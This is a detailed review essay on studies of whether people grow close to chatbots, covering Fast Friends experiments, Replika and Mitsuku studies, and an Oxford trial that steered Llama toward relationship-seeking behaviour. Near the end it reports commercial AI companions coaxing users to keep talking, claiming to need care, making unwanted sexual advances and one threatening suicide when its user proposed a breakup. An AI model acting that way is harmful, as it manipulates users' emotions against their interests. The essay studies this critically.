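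The researchers attribute the deep-talk result to greater self-disclosure in the AI's answers. On LIWC, the word-counting program, PaLM 2's answers scored 38.0 for self-disclosure and the students' scored 32.3. Participants whose partners disclosed more tended to feel closer to them (a correlation of .24) and to disclose a little more themselves (.18). The explanation is plausible, since self-disclosure carries no risk for a language model. But the evidence comes from only twelve sets of deep answers, six from each source. PaLM 2's answers may also have been warmer or better organised than those of the students, who were asked to answer each question within 90 seconds, and either difference could explain the correlation.

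The AI's advantage looks smaller after accounting for the starting scores. Participants gave these scores before the first of the eight questions, when everyone had read the same kind of AI-written introduction. The group about to receive PaLM 2's deep answers was already 0.37 points ahead of the group about to receive the students' answers, presumably by chance. That is more than half of the final gap of 0.63 points. Closeness rose 0.26 points more in the PaLM 2 group, a difference small enough to be chance as well.

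The researchers had committed in advance to comparing only final scores, partly because the introductions might already have influenced the starting scores. That choice was legitimate, but the headline result therefore includes the head start. When they compared the rises in scores across both kinds of talk, human and AI answers were practically equivalent. It is safer to conclude that PaLM 2, passed off as a person, made people feel about as close as real students did. The model is now several generations old, so this is weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

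### Live conversations with rising depth

In *Can LLMs and humans be friends?*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025) had people talk live with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which took on an invented personality and answered the same questions they did. The researchers used 33 of the original 36 questions, leaving out three about what partners had in common or liked about each other. The participants were young South Korean adults, 29 in one study and 53 in another, who rated their closeness after each set of questions. In the smaller study, average closeness rose from 2.27 to 2.68 and then 3.52 on a seven-point scale. Closeness also rose in the larger study, but people did not become reliably more eager to work with their AI partner.

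Hong and colleagues conclude that gradually deepening disclosure increases intimacy, and they contrast it with earlier research in which chatbots disclosed a fixed amount throughout. But every participant in their study got questions of rising depth. Without a group that got questions of constant depth, or one that made small talk, the study can't show whether people felt closer because the questions deepened or because they had been chatting for longer. In Freiburg, closeness rose by about a point during small talk too.

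The paper also contains a reporting error. Its average closeness scores for each type of AI personality are identical in the two studies to the third decimal place. These scores fit the larger study's overall starting score of 2.86 but not the smaller one's 2.27, so the smaller study's figures are probably missing. The error doesn't affect the overall rise in closeness, which the paper reports separately, but it makes the findings about personality hard to check.

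### Knowing that the partner is an AI

People who use an assistant normally know it is an AI, so experiments that disguise the AI are only indirectly relevant to them. The Freiburg researchers recruited another 170 students and told them they would be interacting with an AI, although some of them read answers from human students. After deep talk, closeness averaged 3.72 in this group and 4.17 among students who thought their partner was human, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

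People who were told their partner was an AI still grew closer to it. Their scores rose by 1.03 points, compared with 1.21 for those who believed their partner was human. More than half of the final gap between the groups existed before the deep questions began. The label may therefore have lowered people's expectations more than it slowed the growth of closeness, though chance could also have contributed to the starting gap here.

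The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The published averages imply that closeness was about 3.7 for both AI and human answers when they were labelled as AI, so the AI's advantage seems to disappear. But the test of whether the label changed that advantage was inconclusive (p = .155).

The AI in this experiment also presented itself as having a human life. Students who had just learned that their partner was an AI then read about its age, home town and most treasured memory. Some of them may have disliked the pretence rather than the AI. If an assistant made no claim to a human life, the AI label might reduce closeness less, or the assistant might have fewer personal details to build closeness with.

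Other researchers have found no significant effect of the label. In *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot*, Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026) set up a mock dating service for Canadians and Germans. The 307 people in the analysis answered ten of the Fast Friends questions, then read the answers of a "match" presented as either a human or an AI. ChatGPT had written all of the matches' answers.

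An earlier version of the paper, *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT* (2025), reports average IOS scores of 4.11 for the human label and 3.85 for the AI label. With groups of this size, the true gap could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.6 points, which includes an effect as large as the one in Freiburg.

The analysis may also have hidden part of the effect. The researchers adjusted for how much people liked the answers, and people rated the answers lower when they believed an AI had written them (5.09 against 5.39). If the label reduces closeness by making the same words less likeable, this adjustment removes part of the label's effect. The researchers also excluded 192 people who misidentified their match as human or AI. This was reasonable because the label can only work on people who believe it, but they were excluded after random assignment, so the remaining groups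 may have differed in more than the label.

The label made no significant difference in Hong and colleagues' larger study either, but 53 people are too few to reliably detect an effect of the size found in Freiburg. Folk, Yu and Dunn report a stronger null result in *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?* They had 801 people share good news with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a human. How people felt afterwards depended on whether the partner was supportive, but not on whether they thought it was a chatbot or a human. Together, these studies suggest that knowing the partner is an AI reduces closeness slightly at most.

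### Disclosure or responsiveness?

Reciprocal disclosure could explain these results, but so could responsiveness, which Reis and Shaver put at the centre of intimacy. The two occur together in ordinary conversation, so the most informative experiments separate them.

The Freiburg partners disclosed things but never responded to what participants said. Closeness still rose by about one picture, so people can feel somewhat closer without a real response. But it rose almost as much during small talk, which is hard to explain if deep disclosure is what matters. Deep questions did bring people closer than small talk in the experiments by Aron and colleagues and by Leckfor and colleagues, where partners could respond to each other. Perhaps opening up brings people closer mainly when someone reacts to it. But the Freiburg exchange was also much shorter than the original, with eight questions instead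 of 36, and that alone could explain the different results.

Another difficulty is that people can feel understood by a partner who has not read anything they wrote. A student who describes a lonely first term and then reads that the partner was lonely too may well take this as sympathy. The Freiburg design removed responsiveness, but participants may still have felt that their partner was responding to them, and the researchers did not report measuring this.

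Telari and colleagues also separated the two explanations, but by changing how a chatbot replied. In their first study, 163 people chatted with it for eight minutes about whatever they liked. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to be warm and empathetic and another to be factual, and left a third on its default setting. People felt closer to the warm version than to either of the others. Dolan reports that the default version performed much like the factual one. All three versions used the same model, so a few lines of instructions were enough to make the difference.

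Their second study also varied the depth of the questions, and the warm style again increased closeness. Deeper questions helped only indirectly, through what people disclosed in response. The experiment by Folk and colleagues also found that the partner's supportiveness mattered, even though people were sharing good news rather than secrets.

Responsiveness therefore has better support than the AI's own disclosures as an explanation for closeness to chatbots. Two teams changed the style of reply and saw people's feelings change, while the evidence that an AI's disclosures matter is mostly a correlation across twelve sets of answers. Disclosure by the user still plays a part, because a chatbot can't show that it understands something it hasn't been told. A warm style also involves more than responsiveness. Telari and colleagues designed theirs to seem human-like as well as empathetic, and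 a chatbot that sounds more human may also say more about itself. Settling the matter would require an experiment that independently varies whether a chatbot discloses and whether it responds to the user's message, while keeping the questions the same.

More warmth is not always better, either. Participants in Hong and colleagues' smaller study complained that GPT-4o agreed with everything and that its empathy felt mechanical. For the larger study, the researchers had the model check its drafts and rewrite them in a more casual style, and let it express empathy only about concerns that suited its assigned personality. Many participants then found it surprisingly natural, but about 19 percent of those whose chatbot had a personality similar to their own, or a neutral one, still found the empathy excessive. One described it as "almost too inhumanly positive". People whose chatbot had the opposite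 personality did not make this complaint.

### What a single session leaves open

Each of these experiments lasted a single session, so none could measure escalation from one session to the next. Even within a session, the depth of a Fast Friends conversation is weak evidence of what either partner wanted, because the experimenters chose the order of the questions, which move from dinner guests to crying. The person who chooses the questions therefore has a lot of control over how deep the conversation goes. An assistant that asked its user steadily more personal questions would be putting her through something like the Fast Friends procedure without her agreement.

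Most people in these studies had agreed to get acquainted with someone, unlike a user who wants to know how to dry jasmine flowers. The experiments show that a conversation with an AI can produce a feeling of closeness under favourable conditions, but not how often conversations about tasks become more personal.

In their first session, the Freiburg students moved up by about one picture in a quarter of an hour, starting from around the third of nine. At that rate they would reach the last picture in their sixth session, so growth has to slow down at some point, and it may stop or reverse once the novelty wears off. Measuring closeness only before and after one conversation can't show which of these will happen.

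Feeling close to a partner is also different from wanting to talk to them again. Seven weeks later, Aron and colleagues could ask whether their students had talked again or sat together in class. The Freiburg students had no partner to go back to, since half of the partners were fictional and the others had written their answers beforehand.

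## Does closeness to a chatbot keep growing over weeks?

People can feel closer to a chatbot after one conversation, but the first researchers to follow them through several conversations disagreed about whether that closeness keeps growing. In an experiment with one chatbot, people's feelings toward it weakened from one conversation to the next. In interviews about another, users described friendships that deepened over months. These studies date from 2021 to 2023 and involved much weaker systems than today's, so they no longer show what chatbots can do. Their disagreement still matters because newer studies also differ in who took part, who dropped out and what the researchers measured.

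### The early studies

In 2021, Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis of Tilburg University published an experiment in which 118 people talked to Mitsuku, a chatbot now called Kuki that had won the Loebner Prize for the most human-like computer program five times. The participants, mostly students according to the university, had seven conversations of at least five minutes over three weeks. After each one, they filled in a questionnaire on social attraction, self-disclosure, intimacy, empathy, the quality of the interaction and how competently Mitsuku communicated. Scores declined over the conversations, and feelings of friendship were low. After the first conversation, people found Mitsuku predictable and enjoyed talking to it less.

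Marita Skjuve and her colleagues in Norway ran three projects with Replika users, which form the basis of the thesis *A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development*. For the first, *My Chatbot Companion* (Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues, 2021), they interviewed 18 people who already had a friendship with their Replika. These users remembered starting out of curiosity and keeping the talk superficial, then soon discussing their feelings. Once the relationship had settled, some talked to Replika less often but still valued it.

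The other two projects followed new users for 12 weeks. In the second, interviews with 25 users showed that relationships mostly formed gradually, but that people differed a lot in when they began to confide and what happened afterwards. Technical problems and unpredictable behaviour held some relationships back and ended others. In the third, 28 people answered questionnaires every two weeks about what they disclosed. The two groups overlapped, so the third project does not independently confirm the second.

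The Replika studies don't show disclosure growing steadily either. The 28 new users talked about a wide range of topics, from emotional problems to everyday activities, but the range sometimes narrowed as the relationship matured, whereas social penetration theory predicts that it widens. Perhaps some users found the few subjects they wanted to discuss with Replika and dropped the rest. The depth of disclosure followed several patterns. It is also unclear how soon people open up, since the established users remembered doing so quickly while the new users varied. People looking back on a friendship that worked out may well remember its slow beginning as shorter than it was, and the first project included nobody who had tried Replika and given up.

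### Four weeks with a new chatbot

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang and colleagues first surveyed 303 American users of the companion apps Replika and Character.ai about their companions. They then invited some of these users to talk to a new chatbot, Study Bot, once a week for four weeks. Study Bot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had a plain chat window with no avatar. From the second session on, it received the participant's earlier conversations as context.

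These are average scores on seven-point scales:

| Measure | Own companion | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 4.84 | 4.63 | 4.17 | 4.54 | 4.65 |
| Engagement | 4.43 | 4.25 | 3.86 | 3.97 | 4.24 |
| Depth of disclosure | 4.66 | 3.81 | 3.73 | 4.00 | 4.17 |
| Intensity of relationship | 3.98 | 3.23 | 3.04 | 3.28 | 3.37 |
| People answering | 303 | 110 | 95 | 91 | 84 |

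Hwang and colleagues conclude that people's ratings of Study Bot began to approach their ratings of their own companions in week 3, a pattern they find in 16 of 22 measures. But the Study Bot ratings had moved away from the companion ratings in week 2, and much of the later change only reversed that move. Average attachment was almost the same after four conversations (4.65) as after one (4.63).

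The week 1 score is also hard to take literally, since attachment means a lasting bond and these people had known Study Bot for one session. Participants who rated their own companions highly tended to rate Study Bot highly too, which the researchers call a carry-over effect. Experienced users may quickly fall into a familiar way of relating to a chatbot. Some people also choose high numbers on any questionnaire, which would produce the same correlation.

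The evidence of real growth is stronger for depth of disclosure, which ended clearly above its starting point but still below the depth people reported with their own companions. The paper's trend analysis lists depth as having "diverged over time", but its week-by-week comparisons show the gap narrowing from 0.96 points to 0.54.

Hwang and colleagues also estimate that, on most of the converging measures, people's ratings of Study Bot would match those of their own companions after two to four more sessions. They got this estimate by fitting a U-shaped curve to four weeks of data. Such a curve climbs faster and faster, so if it held for another couple of months, people would become far more attached to Study Bot than to the companions they had chosen. The curve is safer to use as a description of those four weeks than as a forecast.

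The researchers describe Study Bot as generic and not designed for companionship, but its instructions began by telling the model that it was an AI companion. Everyone who talked to it also already used a companion app. We can therefore learn little from the results about someone like the jasmine user, who came for drying instructions and had no companion to compare the assistant with.

### Shorter messages and higher ratings

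*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used a much newer model and far more frequent conversations. It tested PAIR, a companion agent that helps people manage their emotions and runs mainly on Claude Opus 4.8. Participants told PAIR about something that had happened, then rated their feelings before and after a short guided conversation. Every evening, PAIR summarised the day in up to 150 words, including any corrections the user had made, and used the summary in later conversations.

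The 19 people in the analysis completed 1,093 sessions in 14 days, or about four a day each. Their messages became shorter over the two weeks, while their ratings of PAIR's helpfulness rose. The number of sessions per day did not reliably rise or fall.

Messages may get shorter because PAIR's memory already holds the background, as with the jasmine user's "It happened again", and not because the relationship is cooling. Participants said that remembered experiences made the support feel more personal, though PAIR also repeated advice and forgot some corrections. Fatigue could shorten messages too, since by the end the average participant had described what was on their mind nearly 60 times.

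The higher ratings are easier to interpret, but they concern help, which can increase without any growth in closeness. The steady number of sessions isn't good evidence of attachment either, because participants were paid up to $80 in gift cards, depending partly on how many days they completed.

### Scripts and assigned partners

One possible reason for the early disagreement is that Mitsuku mostly relied on scripts. Scripted chatbots repeat themselves, give every user the same answers and usually can't refer to earlier conversations. People could exhaust Mitsuku's repertoire in a way they couldn't with a language model. Mitsuku also often gave replies that didn't fit the conversation.

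Khyati Sharma compared the two chatbots more directly in a thesis at Thapar University in India. People spent four weeks with either Replika or Kuki, and those using Replika engaged more, which Sharma credits partly to its memory. This fits the explanation, but the products differ in many other ways, and a student thesis is fairly weak evidence.

The early studies also differed in how participants started using the chatbot. Croes and Antheunis recruited people to talk to Mitsuku, while Skjuve and her colleagues studied people who were already using Replika or had recently taken it up. Someone who downloads a companion app presumably wants something from it and can delete it if it disappoints them, whereas a student who joins an experiment may not want anything from the chatbot and has to keep talking to it until the experiment ends.

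In *Connect With Me*, Christoforakos, Feicht and colleagues (2021) required 58 people to use Replika for at least five minutes a day for two weeks in summer 2020. Those who talked to it for longer, or found the conversations more intense, tended to feel more socially connected to it. Christoforakos and colleagues interpret this as a sign that regular interaction fosters connection, but people who felt connected could equally have chosen to talk for longer.

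Some people in an organised study do open up more over time. In *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, caregivers talked to Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a programme to help them cope. They spoke for about 2.8 seconds longer with each session and felt they were disclosing more. However, the session number explained only 8.1 percent of the variation in speaking time and 1.6 percent in perceived disclosure. The caregivers had distress to talk about, which many of the students talking to Mitsuku probably did not. A participant's reason for talking may therefore matter more than who arranged the conversations.

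### When the novelty wears off

A novelty effect is the extra interest people take in something because it is new. Croes and Antheunis used it to explain the drop after the first conversation with Mitsuku. The week 2 dip in Study Bot's ratings looks similar, so a modern language model doesn't seem to prevent the effect.

However, a simple novelty effect does not explain why Study Bot's ratings then recovered. Interest can return, as it did for the college students in *Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction*, who kept a robot kitten for six weeks while living in relative social isolation. They alternated between enjoying the kitten's familiarity and wanting it to surprise them, and encounters with other people could make it feel new again. An assistant might similarly regain some novelty when its provider replaces the underlying model or adds a voice. A researcher who saw closeness rise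 the following week could easily mistake the rise for a growing relationship.

Longer studies would help separate novelty from lasting change, but researchers don't agree on what counts as long. *The impact of encouraging utterances*, a six-week study of a conversational robot, cites two minimums proposed in robot research, either five sessions or three sessions on consecutive days. The four weekly sessions with Study Bot meet neither. The seven conversations with Mitsuku meet the first, as do the ten daily sessions in Sumida and colleagues' memory study and the month of weekday sessions in Kirk and colleagues' randomised trial. Both minimums seem low for studying relationships, since a person could meet either in less than a week.

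### How dropout can look like growth

People who don't enjoy talking to a chatbot are more likely to stop, which changes the average closeness among the users who remain. Suppose five users rate their closeness once a week. If the person who feels least close leaves each week, the average rises even though nobody's feelings change.

| User | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
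| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 3 | Left |
| E | 2 | Left | Left |
| **Average** | **4.0** | **4.5** | **5.0** |

The average rises by a full point although nobody has grown closer. Even if everyone who stayed had become 0.2 points less close each week, the average would still have risen from 4.0 to 4.6.

Following only A, B and C would remove the false rise, since their average is 5.0 throughout. But it would leave out the people who disliked the chatbot, so 5.0 would overstate how close a new user is likely to feel. Christoforakos and colleagues included only people who completed all three weekly questionnaires. Quan and colleagues analysed the 19 of their 24 recruits who did not withdraw. The rise in PAIR's helpfulness ratings is therefore probably not due to dropout, but it may not apply to people who would drop out.

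Hwang and colleagues report that people who were less engaged with Study Bot were more likely to drop out, and warn that this may exaggerate their results. Between weeks 2 and 4, the number of people answering fell from 95 to 84, and average attachment rose from 4.17 to 4.65. If those 84 had all answered in week 2 as well, a rough calculation from the published averages shows that dropout alone could explain the rise only if the 11 who left had an average attachment of about 0.5. That is impossible because the scale starts at 1, so at least some of the people who stayed must have become more attached after week 2.

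The average barely moved between week 1 and week 4, but 26 fewer people answered in week 4. If those 26 had started one point below the overall average, the other 84 would have started at about 4.94 and ended at 4.65. In that case, the people who stayed would have become less attached over the month, and dropout would have hidden the decline. Hwang and colleagues could show whether this happened by publishing separate first-week scores for those who left and those who stayed.

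Dropout is a poor explanation for the decline with Mitsuku. If the least interested people had left that experiment, their leaving should have raised the average, so the true decline would have been steeper than reported.

### Different measures and different people

Transcripts from the Mitsuku experiment show a different pattern from its questionnaires. Croes, Antheunis and colleagues (2022), in *I Am in Your Computer While We Talk to Each Other*, analysed all 420 conversations of 60 randomly selected participants. Human coders marked each statement that disclosed something personal and rated its intimacy from 1, for biographical facts, to 3, for fears, emotions and sources of shame.

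About a quarter of what participants typed was self-disclosure, with an average intimacy of 1.63. Neither figure changed reliably between the first conversation and the seventh, even though self-disclosure declined in the questionnaires. The coders measured disclosure as a share of each conversation, so they would not have noticed if people disclosed less because they talked less. With 60 participants, they could also have missed a small decline. But it is quite possible that participants kept answering Mitsuku much as before while feeling less and less that they were confiding in anyone.

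Disclosure may have held steady because Mitsuku kept asking questions at much the same rate. Participants disclosed more in conversations where Mitsuku asked more questions, and their disclosures were more intimate when the questions were. These links were about as strong in the last conversation as in the first. Mitsuku's own disclosures fell from 28 percent of its statements to 20 percent, with no detectable effect on how often participants reciprocated. Steady disclosure may therefore reflect the chatbot's questions more than the user's feelings. However, the evidence is correlational, and talkative users may also have prompted more questions.

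Averages can also hide relationships that develop in opposite directions. *Can We Be Friends with GPT?* (2024), a thesis based on 11 case studies, argues that the contradictory findings come partly from comparing group averages in the laboratory with individuals in everyday life. If ten people become one point closer to a chatbot and ten others become one point less close, the group average stays the same. An interviewer who met all 20 would report large individual differences, as Skjuve and her colleagues did, but one who met only the first ten would report that closeness grows.

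The studies give little reason to expect closeness to keep growing in most people who talk to a chatbot for a few weeks. Average ratings tend to fall after the first meeting, and in the one clear recovery, with Study Bot, attachment only returned to its starting level. The best evidence that closeness can keep growing comes from people who chose a companion app and kept using it. They are a minority of unknown size, because none of these researchers counted everyone who started.

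## What happens when an AI is made to seek a relationship?

Most researchers who followed people over several weeks gave everyone the same chatbot, so they couldn't tell how much of any change in closeness came from the chatbot's behaviour. Measuring that requires varying the behaviour at random, which Kirk and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute did for a month with about 2,000 people. Their trial, published in December 2025, is the best evidence so far that an AI's behaviour can make people more attached to it, but there is much weaker evidence that it makes attachment keep growing.

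### Adjusting the dose

Relationship-seeking behaviour is output that invites a social bond. In this trial it included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, signs of caring about the user, and gradually increasing self-disclosure.

A developer could ask for all this in a written instruction, but models follow such instructions unevenly and users can talk them out of it. The researchers used a steering vector instead. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers that each modify them. Some directions in the space of possible activations correspond to traits of the output, such as how friendly it sounds. A steering vector is a list of numbers that points in one such direction. Software adds it to the activations at one layer while the model is running:

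steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the dose. At 0 the model behaves as usual, positive values make it more relationship-seeking, and negative values make it colder and more formal. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. If the jasmine user asked how to dry her flowers, a model at −1 might only list the steps, while one at +1 might add that it has always loved the scent and ask who the tea is for.

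To find the right direction, the researchers had three language models write thousands of test cases, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. A training algorithm then adjusted the vector to increase this quantity:

S = log(P₁(seeking) / P₀(seeking)) − log(P₁(avoiding) / P₀(avoiding))

P₀ is the probability that the model gives a reply without the vector, and P₁ is the probability with it. If adding the vector doubles the probability of the seeking reply and halves the probability of the avoiding one, S is log 2 + log 2, or about 1.4. The vector was also trained to produce the opposite change when subtracted, so the same vector works in both directions.

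The method needs access to a model's activations, so the researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. In a calibration study with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with the dose, and the replies stayed coherent. An AI grader's scores for relationship-seeking, on a ten-point scale, rose by 2.39 points per unit of λ. Written instructions at matching levels raised the scores by 1.83 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 0.78 with GPT-4o.

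The vector changes all of the AI's relationship-seeking behaviors at once, so the trial can't show whether people became attached because the AI talked about itself, sounded warm or was funny. The single-session experiments had left much the same question open.

### A month of conversations

The 2,028 participants, UK adults chosen to match the census, had a short conversation with the AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose, a type of topic (emotional and personal matters, or UK policy debates) and a model with or without access to their earlier conversations. This made 20 combinations, with about 100 people in each. A separate study gave another 1,506 people a single conversation and questioned them again a month later.

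Eighty-nine percent of participants finished the longer study, so dropout is less of a worry than it was with Study Bot. A third had already used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants.

Participants rated the AI after every conversation and answered questions about attachment every week. This table shows average differences in points on scales from 0 to 100. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

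| Measure | Relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding AI | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6* |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2* | −4.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | +1.9* |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
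| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.4 |

Because the researchers assigned the doses at random, lonely or talkative people should have been about equally common at every dose, so the AI very likely caused the differences in the first column. But those differences are between the two positive doses and the two negative ones, leaving out the unsteered model. A provider that only toned down an ordinary assistant should expect smaller changes.

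### What changed over the four weeks

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding one. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Kirk and colleagues describe this as habituation, but falling ratings of the relationship-seeking AI account for only about half of the change. Those ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding AI rose by 0.19. Helpfulness ratings stayed steady and barely differed between the two.

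Companies commonly train their models on people's preferences between replies in short, isolated conversations, which is when a relationship-seeking style has its greatest advantage. Collecting feedback after a month would weaken the incentive to make models seek relationships but, going by these figures, wouldn't reverse it, since the relationship-seeking AI was still ahead after 20 sessions.

The researchers measured separation distress, one aspect of attachment, with a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose over the month at every dose, and faster at higher doses. Weekly growth was 0.61 points greater for each unit of λ, so the gap between people at +1 and people at −1 would widen by 3.7 points over the three weeks between the first and last questionnaires. This is a small effect, and it only just reached the usual threshold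 for statistical significance (p = .045).

Most of the rise also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI. "Finished this week" meant a weekend break in the first three weeks but the end of daily access in the fourth, so a bond that had not grown since week 2 could still have produced a higher answer in week 4. I think the last week is the best time to look for attachment, because people show it when they face separation, but that makes the final answers better evidence that attachment existed than that it was growing.

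Distress of this kind also occurs outside experiments. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users of AI companions grieve when an update changes the companion's personality.

Meanwhile, over the four weeks, people felt less and less connected to the AI and less understood by it, and the decline was somewhat faster at higher doses. Participants with a relationship-seeking AI still felt far more understood on average over the month. But if intimacy grows through feeling understood, as Reis and Shaver proposed, then intimacy was shrinking during this period.

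Relationship-seeking AI moved people 14.5 points towards seeing it as a friend, one of the largest effects in the trial, although the average participant still saw it as more of a tool. These ratings also levelled off, with the shift complete by the end of the first week.

The clearest growth was in the effect of the topic. In week 1, people assigned emotional topics were 4.2 points more comfortable sharing personal thoughts than people assigned political ones. By week 4, that gap had grown to 9.3 points, and the gap in reliance had grown from 7.2 points to 10.1. The topic also had a larger average effect than the AI's manner on both measures. To understand what drives a relationship, it may therefore be more important for evaluators to find out who keeps bringing up personal matters (in this trial, the experimenters, who chose the topics) than to measure how warm the replies are.

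### Why the strongest dose was not the most effective

People liked the AI most, and became most attached to it, at a dose of +0.5. That dose also had the greatest effect on whether they saw the AI as a friend and wanted AI companionship in future. These effects were weaker at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost but not quite human. An AI that claims a childhood or gushes about a user's day may strike people as fake.

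The study tested only five doses, so the location of the peak is approximate. If +0.5 did best, the true maximum could be anywhere between 0 and +1. The peak may also depend on the model. Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024 and was much smaller than the leading systems even then. A more capable model might make the same amount of warmth feel natural, which would move the peak towards higher doses. People who have chosen a romantic companion might also tolerate more warmth than a cross-section of the British public.

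The researchers estimated how much relationship-seeking behaviour existing models show. They gave 100 test prompts to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). The median 2025 model behaved like Llama steered at a dose of 0.28, a little over half the most effective dose in the trial.

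Nobody appears to have extended this series to the models of 2026. If the trend had continued, the typical model would now be at about +0.7, since 0.95 points corresponds to roughly 0.4 units of λ on the calibration tests' scale. That would put it past the peak, where further warmth reduces attachment. This is a crude guess, because the two sets of scores came from different graders and prompts. Providers may also have changed course. OpenAI already let users choose between friendly and professional tones in late 2025, so a single product can now give different users different doses. Replies to test prompts also don't include whatever a product adds through memory or notifications.

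### Would people stay to say goodbye?

At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. In the month-long study, 44 percent chose to do it. They had averaged 65.6 for separation distress, compared with 35.9 for those who finished immediately, so the choice and the distress score seem to measure something in common.

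Among people who had talked to the AI only once, 28 percent said goodbye. The difference fits the idea that attachment builds through repeated conversations, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies. People willing to sign up for a month of daily chats may already be more interested in AI, or more patient with experiments.

The comparison between doses is randomized, but its results are less clear. Goodbyes were most common with moderately relationship-seeking AI, but they were also fairly common with the coldest version (−1). Averaged over the positive and negative doses, relationship-seeking made no reliable difference (p = .389). The researchers suspect that people said goodbye to the coldest version because they were curious how such a formal system would respond. Its replies evidently disappointed some of them, as 15.8 percent felt worse about the AI after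 saying goodbye, compared with at most 3.5 percent at the other doses.

Curiosity was probably not equally common at every dose, so it could have affected the results. The test would be more informative if the researchers also asked people why they stayed, or sorted the farewells by whether they contained any affection.

### The effect of memory was small

Half of the participants had an AI that could draw on their earlier conversations. They gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 when asked whether the AI seemed to remember, compared with 33.0 among the other participants. Memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the AI, or on their wellbeing. But it moved people 3.0 points towards seeing the AI as a friend and made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious to them. It also improved a few measures of the relationship over time, but had no detectable effect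 on most.

Half the participants used an AI with memory and half used one without. The margin of error on the friendship rating was about 2.5 points either way, so a large effect of memory on similar measures would have been hard to miss.

This may be partly because people can mistake a warm manner for memory. They rated relationship-seeking models 8.9 points higher for remembering them, even when the models had no access to earlier conversations. The setting may also have limited how much memory could help. Recalling what someone thought about rail fares is of little use to an AI when the experimenters have assigned a conversation about housing policy. By contrast, the jasmine user's assistant could ask about a batch of flowers she had actually left to dry. The trial also tested something different from the ten-day study by Sumida and colleagues, which gave every student an agent with memory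 and examined what was associated with feeling remembered.

### Mood and wellbeing

Talking with the relationship-seeking AI left people in a slightly better mood than talking with the relationship-avoiding one, by 2.9 points out of 100, but the benefit shrank over the month. The researchers also combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing into one score for emotional health and another for social health. After four weeks, relationship-seeking had changed neither score (the estimates were −0.02 and +0.05 standard deviations), and effects much larger than 0.1 standard deviations look unlikely.

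After a month of conversations with an AI, people who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.09 standard deviations. The emotional group did no worse than people who had talked to the AI once, while the political group did better, by 0.16 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues therefore describe emotional conversations as a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. The one-time and month-long groups came from studies that recruited separately, which weakens this comparison but doesn't explain why only the political group did better. It isn't obvious why discussing politics with an AI would improve emotional health.

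### How the trial differs from ordinary use

The researchers paid participants to come back every weekday, so the trial shows what a fixed amount of contact does to an average person. It can't show how much contact people would choose, which might be what a relationship-seeking AI affects most.

The AI in the trial also had limited means of pursuing anyone, because its conversations were short and the experimenters decided when they took place. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Hiniker (2026) used diaries and interviews to follow 16 young adults in romantic relationships with commercial AI companions. These companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and moved the relationship forward unprompted, sometimes with unwanted sexual advances. One produced a suicide threat when its user suggested breaking up. The study is too small to show how common such behaviour is, but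 some products do go well beyond jokes and simulated feelings, so the trial could easily understate their effects.

Participants were more susceptible to the AI's influence if they were lonelier, used AI heavily or already liked the idea of a sociable AI. Religious participants and members of racial minorities were also more susceptible.

### Does wanting more while liking less show dependence?

The most widely repeated claim from the trial is that people came to want the AI more while liking it less. The idea comes from addiction research, where the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge argued that wanting a drug and enjoying it are separate processes, and that wanting can grow even when enjoyment does not.

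Kirk and colleagues took daily ratings of how engaging and likeable the AI was as "liking", and weekly separation distress as "wanting". They then estimated whether each rose or fell for each participant:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers regard the 23.4 percent as showing signs of becoming dependent on the AI. For most people the two rose or fell together, and more than half liked the AI more as the month went on.

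To show how much relationship-seeking contributed, the researchers used the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must receive an exposure for one additional person to be harmed:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with the exposure − risk without it)

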